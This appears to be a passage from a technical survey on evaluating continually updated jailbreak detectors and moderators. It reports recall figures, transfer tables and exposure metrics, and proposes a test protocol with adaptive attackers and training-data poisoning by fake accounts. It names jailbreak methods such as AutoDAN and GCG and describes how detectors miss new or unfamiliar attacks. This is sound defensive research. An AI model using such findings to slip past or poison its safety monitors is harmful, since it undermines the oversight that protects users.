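θ(t) = Update(θ(t−1), D(t))

Here D(t) is the traffic in period t and θ(t−1) is the version trained on earlier periods. The operator records the false positive rate in the same way. In the next example, a new jailbreak appears in week 3.

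| Week | Attacks | Caught before training on that week | Caught after training on that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 97 |
| 2 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 100 | 85 | 97 |
| Total | 400 | 287 (72%) | 389 (97%) |

Users had the 72% level of protection, because the version that catches 98 of week 3's attacks didn't exist until that week was over. The test also has to reproduce labelling delays. If reviewers need two weeks to label a batch, the moderator shouldn't receive week 3's labels until the end of week 5.

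Yang and colleagues followed this order one prompt at a time, recording AdaptiveGuard's verdict on each attack before training the model on it. But their main results, which come from separate test prompts, show how quickly the model learned rather than how many attacks it missed while learning.

### JailbreaksOverTime

Piet and colleagues built JailbreaksOverTime to test jailbreak detectors in this way. The dataset runs from February to December 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of dated chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked them by hand.

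The other 3,000 are partly simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 templates from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on jailbreaks, and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw was equally likely to weight the templates by their total votes, as a beginner might, or by how fast they were gaining votes, as an experienced user might. For example, if three templates have 100, 60 and 40 votes and are gaining 0, 5 and 15 a day, their chances of selection are 25%, 27.5% and 47.5%. The researchers combined each template with a different harmful request so that a detector couldn't simply memorise the requests.

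The dates of these 3,000 jailbreaks reflect when each template was popular, not when it was recorded in use. The dataset is therefore useful for studying gradual change, but not for measuring how soon a detector would catch an attack after it first appears.

The detector was a 3-billion-parameter language model first trained on a month of human labels. Each week's version classified the following week's prompts. Piet and colleagues then retrained it on all the data collected so far, using either the correct labels or the detector's own.

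Without retraining, the share of jailbreaks missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The recall figures given earlier, 99.7% with retraining and 95.8% without it, cover the whole test at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Recall without retraining was uncertain by about 2 points in either direction across ten runs. At that false positive rate, the detector flags only about 20 of the harmless prompts, so a few unusual ones could move the threshold.

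Self-training worked much less well when the detector started with only a week of human labels:

| Human labels at the start | Weekly retraining | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.3% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| One month | Own verdicts | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One month | Correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | None | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| One week | Own verdicts | 97.5% | 97.3% |
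| One week | Correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With one week of labels at the start, self-training was slightly worse than no retraining at the 1% rate. Recall fell further with less frequent retraining, to 96.7% for monthly updates and 96.3% for updates every two months. With a month of labels at the start, monthly updates did as well as weekly ones in the last month of data.

Piet and colleagues also tried to save computation by retraining on only the half of each week's prompts that the detector was least sure about. Recall at the 1% rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the frozen detector's 98.0%. The detector is most likely to mislabel these prompts, so they are a poor choice for self-training, though they may be a good choice for human review.

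TinyLlama, about a third of the size, depended more on correct labels. Its recall was 93.5% when frozen, 94.6% when trained on its own verdicts and 99.7% when trained on correct labels. When the researchers trained only a final classification layer on the larger model, self-training lowered recall from 96.4% to 95.6%, while correct labels raised it to 99.9%. Self-training therefore matched human labelling only for one model that performed well from the start, and the result may not hold for a smaller moderator.

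The self-trained detector also did badly on attacks unlike those in its training data. Piet and colleagues tested it on AutoDAN and GCG, two methods that automatically search for text that breaks a model's safety training. They counted only the attacks that produced a harmful answer. The detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN attacks and 14% of the GCG attacks. Active monitoring, which tests whether a suspected jailbreak also works with other harmful questions, caught 51% of the AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the GCG attacks.

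On the main dataset, using active monitoring to check everything the detector passed raised recall from 99.8% to 99.9% and false positives from 1% to 1.1%. A small gain is to be expected, because the dataset contains few attacks the detector would miss. All of these tests ran offline.

### Scoring every version on every threat

Test-then-train scores show how well a moderator did when each threat arrived, but not whether it still catches that threat months later. To check this, the team can score every version on every threat. Ming and colleagues published these scores for the six rounds of SESG, Sangfor's production update system. From left to right, v1 is the moderator after the classical-Chinese round, v2 is the moderator after the territorial round, and so on.

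| F1 (%) | Classical Chinese | Territorial claims | Physical harm | Gambling | Role-play | Mathematical symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 72.68 | 21.56 | 60.96 | 52.42 | 84.13 | 57.95 |
| v1 | 96.65 | 24.62 | 71.29 | 58.05 | 86.82 | 57.40 |
| v2 | 96.11 | 98.98 | 70.00 | 55.46 | 84.77 | 62.85 |
| v3 | 95.56 | 98.85 | 99.21 | 59.97 | 87.05 | 64.69 |
| v4 | 95.23 | 99.36 | 99.61 | 98.61 | 87.33 | 66.61 |
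| v5 | 96.41 | 98.99 | 99.21 | 99.03 | 98.44 | 68.67 |
| v6 | 96.24 | 99.12 | 99.22 | 98.20 | 97.87 | 97.00 |

Let R(i, j) be the score of version i on threat j. Backward transfer is the average change in a threat's score between its own round and the last version. A negative value means forgetting. The sixth threat has no later version, so the average covers the first five:

Backward transfer = (1/5) Σ [R(6, j) − R(j, j)], for j = 1 to 5

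= (−0.41 + 0.14 + 0.01 − 0.41 − 0.57) / 5 ≈ −0.25 points

Forward transfer is the average gain on a threat before the moderator has trained on it, compared with the first version. It covers the second to sixth threats:

Forward transfer = (1/5) Σ [R(j − 1, j) − R(0, j)], for j = 2 to 6

= (3.06 + 9.04 + 7.55 + 3.20 + 10.72) / 5 ≈ 6.7 points

Sangfor's moderator therefore forgot very little, but learning one threat didn't prepare it well for the next, so each threat still needed its own update. Its scores on those same five threats rose another 36.3 points on average in the rounds that trained it on them. Even after five rounds, v5 scored only 68.67% on mathematical obfuscation.

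Backward transfer looks slightly worse if v6 is compared with each threat's best earlier score rather than the score from its own round. The average drop is then 0.49 points, which is still small.

F1 can also stay almost the same while the errors change. On physical harm, the score of 99.21% for v3 means two missed harms and no false positives among the 184 test cases. The 99.22% for v6 also means two errors, but at least one is a false positive. A team should therefore calculate transfer separately for recall and the false positive rate. Otherwise, a moderator that starts to flag everything unusual could appear to have learned something general about attacks.

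The repair step in the role-play round lowered the score on the still-unseen mathematical attack. Without that drop, average forward transfer would have been 7.6 points instead of 6.7.

### Response times and attacks let through

Accuracy tables leave out how long users were exposed. An operator can measure that, and the cost of the response, with five figures for each threat:

- **Time to detection** runs from the first request that uses the attack until someone confirms that the moderator misses it.
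- **Time to release** runs from that same first request until the new version is in service.
- **Attacks let through** counts the harmful requests of this kind that passed, both before and after the release.
- **False positives per million** counts wrong flags per million harmless requests. A rate of 0.5% is 5,000 per million.
- **Staff hours** include confirmation, labelling, failed rounds and release review.

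Sangfor's published figure of 16 to 24 hours is counted from when the blue team starts confirming a threat, so it leaves out the time the attack went unnoticed. Ming and colleagues don't report how many harmful requests passed in that time. The figure of two staff hours per threat also excludes the manual work on the one threat SESG couldn't handle.

The operator can usually find an attack's first appearance only afterwards, by running the updated moderator on stored traffic. This search misses any early form of the attack that the updated moderator can't detect.

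The average time to detection can also look too short if it leaves out threats that nobody detected. Suppose testers plant ten new attacks, and the operator finds eight of them after two days each but hasn't found the other two after 60 days. The average is two days for the eight it found, but at least 13.6 days for all ten. The operator should therefore also report the share of attacks it never found.

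*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends reporting cost, delay, inconvenience to users and how well a system recovers from failures, along with attack success and false positives. Different systems can do best on different measures, and the fastest update isn't always the safest.

Suppose an attack consists of 100 requests a day for 30 days, and the current moderator misses all of them. One team releases a quick update after one day, and another releases a more careful one after four.

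| | Quick update | Careful update |
|---|---|---|
| Time to release | 1 day | 4 days |
| Recall after release | 80% | 97% |
| Let through before release | 100 | 400 |
| Let through after release | 580 | 78 |
| Total over 30 days | 680 | 478 |

The careful update lets through 202 fewer attacks, although it arrives three days later. The quick update would have been better for an attack that lasted less than about 18 days. An operator can't know in advance how long an attack will last, but can look at how long earlier ones lasted.

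It could also release the quick version first and replace it on day four, which would reduce the total to 238. Suppose the service receives a million harmless requests a day, and the quick version wrongly flags 6,000 of them instead of the usual 5,000. Using it for three days would then stop 240 more attacks than waiting for the careful version, but it would also wrongly block 3,000 more harmless requests, or about 12 for each additional attack stopped.

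### Why replaying old attacks overstates robustness

Replaying old attacks is a good way to check for forgetting, but a poor way to predict how a moderator will do against attackers. The moderator has often trained on those attacks or on close copies of them. Sangfor's v6 scored 97.00% on mathematical obfuscation from its own traffic, and 92.36% on a published attack of the same kind that it hadn't trained on. The published test set contains only attacks, so false positives can't lower the score, and F1 converts directly to recall:

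recall = F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.9236 / 1.0764 ≈ 86%

The moderator therefore missed about one in seven of these attacks. That is still much better than v5, which missed 37%.

The way a team collects old attacks can also exaggerate progress. Suppose each attack on an assistant succeeds half the time, because the assistant's answers vary. The team saves only the successful attempts and later replays them against the unchanged system. About half now fail, which looks like a large improvement. The team can avoid this mistake by also replaying the attacks against the old version whenever it tests a new one.

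Real attackers also keep trying. If a moderator catches 97% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 30 attempts has a 60% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each failure will probably do better. Young cites research in which even simple adaptive attacks got past leading safety-trained models almost every time.

Testers should therefore write new attacks against each version of the moderator, allow the same number of attempts each time, and report how often attacks succeed after one attempt, ten attempts and the full number. Qi and colleagues already generate attacks against the current moderator when they train DARWIN-Guard, but testers should use a different attacker because the moderator has already learned from the training attacker's methods.

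### A protocol for comparing moderators

A fair test of whether continual updating is worthwhile would run a frozen moderator, a periodically retrained one and a continuously adapting one on the same traffic. No such comparison with equal labelling budgets appears to have been published, so the protocol below is a proposal.

The closest example, *SafeCoEvo* (2026), compares fixed and evolving safety systems for AI agents. The evolving systems go through 1,024 episodes in a fixed order and can use only what they learned from earlier ones. A separate test has 300 episodes from four scenarios that don't appear in the first 1,024.

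#### The traffic and the labels

A test of the moderator could use 24 weeks of recorded traffic, with 200,000 requests a week. Testers would insert labelled attacks on planned dates, so that they know when each one first appears. Sandoval and Topcu built their streams similarly, but raised one attack family to 30% of traffic. A more realistic family would grow from 20 requests a week to 200, or one in every 1,000 requests. The stream should also include a new kind of harm in ordinary wording and, to test for false alarms, a harmless surge such as questions about a new phone.

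All three moderators start from the same version, trained on the first four weeks. Each then gets another 10,000 human labels:

| Moderator | When it gets labels | When it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | All 10,000 at the start, from weeks 1 to 4 | Once, before week 5 |
| Periodically retrained | 2,000 every four weeks | Every four weeks |
| Continuously adapting | 500 a week | Every week |

The frozen moderator needs its full share, because otherwise the other two could score better just by having more labelled data. The two updating moderators can choose which requests to send for labelling. A random 500 from a week's traffic would have only about a 5% chance of including any of a new attack family's first 20 requests, so the budget also tests how well they find attacks. Testers should report computation and any use of a teacher model separately.

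Each moderator uses a threshold set from earlier data to judge a week's traffic before training on it. Testers should also hold constant other settings that could affect the scores. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that changing only the date in an assistant's system prompt could raise the share of harmful prompts that an internal monitor missed from 2.4% to between 3.7% and 4.4%. A moderator that reads only the conversation might not be affected, but testers can easily keep the date the same for all three moderators.

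#### The additional tests

Weekly scores alone can't show whether the moderator or the traffic has changed. Every new version should also judge a fixed, human-labeled reference set that no moderator trains on, for example 10,000 harmless requests and 2,000 attacks from the original families. If the weekly score falls but the reference score doesn't, the traffic has probably become harder. If both fall, the update has probably damaged the moderator.

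Testers should also keep three attack families, and harmless requests in the same forms, out of the stream and all training data. The held-out attacks test how well each version handles unfamiliar ones, and the harmless requests test whether it does so by flagging everything that looks strange. The developers shouldn't see the results until the end. An adaptive tester then gets 50 attempts per harmful request against each version, using a separate set of requests.

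The poisoned variant runs the same stream with 30 extra accounts that send misleading messages meant to enter the training data. Pal and colleagues limit how many examples each source can contribute to their test samples, and the poisoned run would show whether similar limits protect the training data. Testers compare each moderator's results on the original requests with and without the poisoning. The frozen moderator has stopped learning, so any change in its results on those requests would mean something is wrong with the test.

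One stream of traffic isn't enough to determine which moderator is better. Sandoval and Topcu point out that their 90 runs without a new attack used different random seeds on the same composed stream, so they weren't independent samples of traffic. Testers should repeat the comparison on traffic from different periods or services and with the attack families in a different order. They should also set a limit on false positives beforehand, then compare how many attacks each moderator misses while staying within that limit.

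#### Testing the two methods together

The same protocol can test online policy distillation and self-adversarial evolution. Testers would run four versions of the continuously adapting moderator: one with neither method, two with one method each, and one with both. All four would have the same labelling budget and limit on false positives.

Suppose 1,000 attacks get through with neither method, 800 with distillation alone, 700 with self-adversarial training alone and 600 with both. Distillation alone stops 200 more attacks and self-adversarial training alone stops 300 more, but together they stop only 400 more, so about 100 attacks would be stopped by either method. Adding distillation to a moderator that already trains against an attacker would stop 100 more attacks instead of 200.
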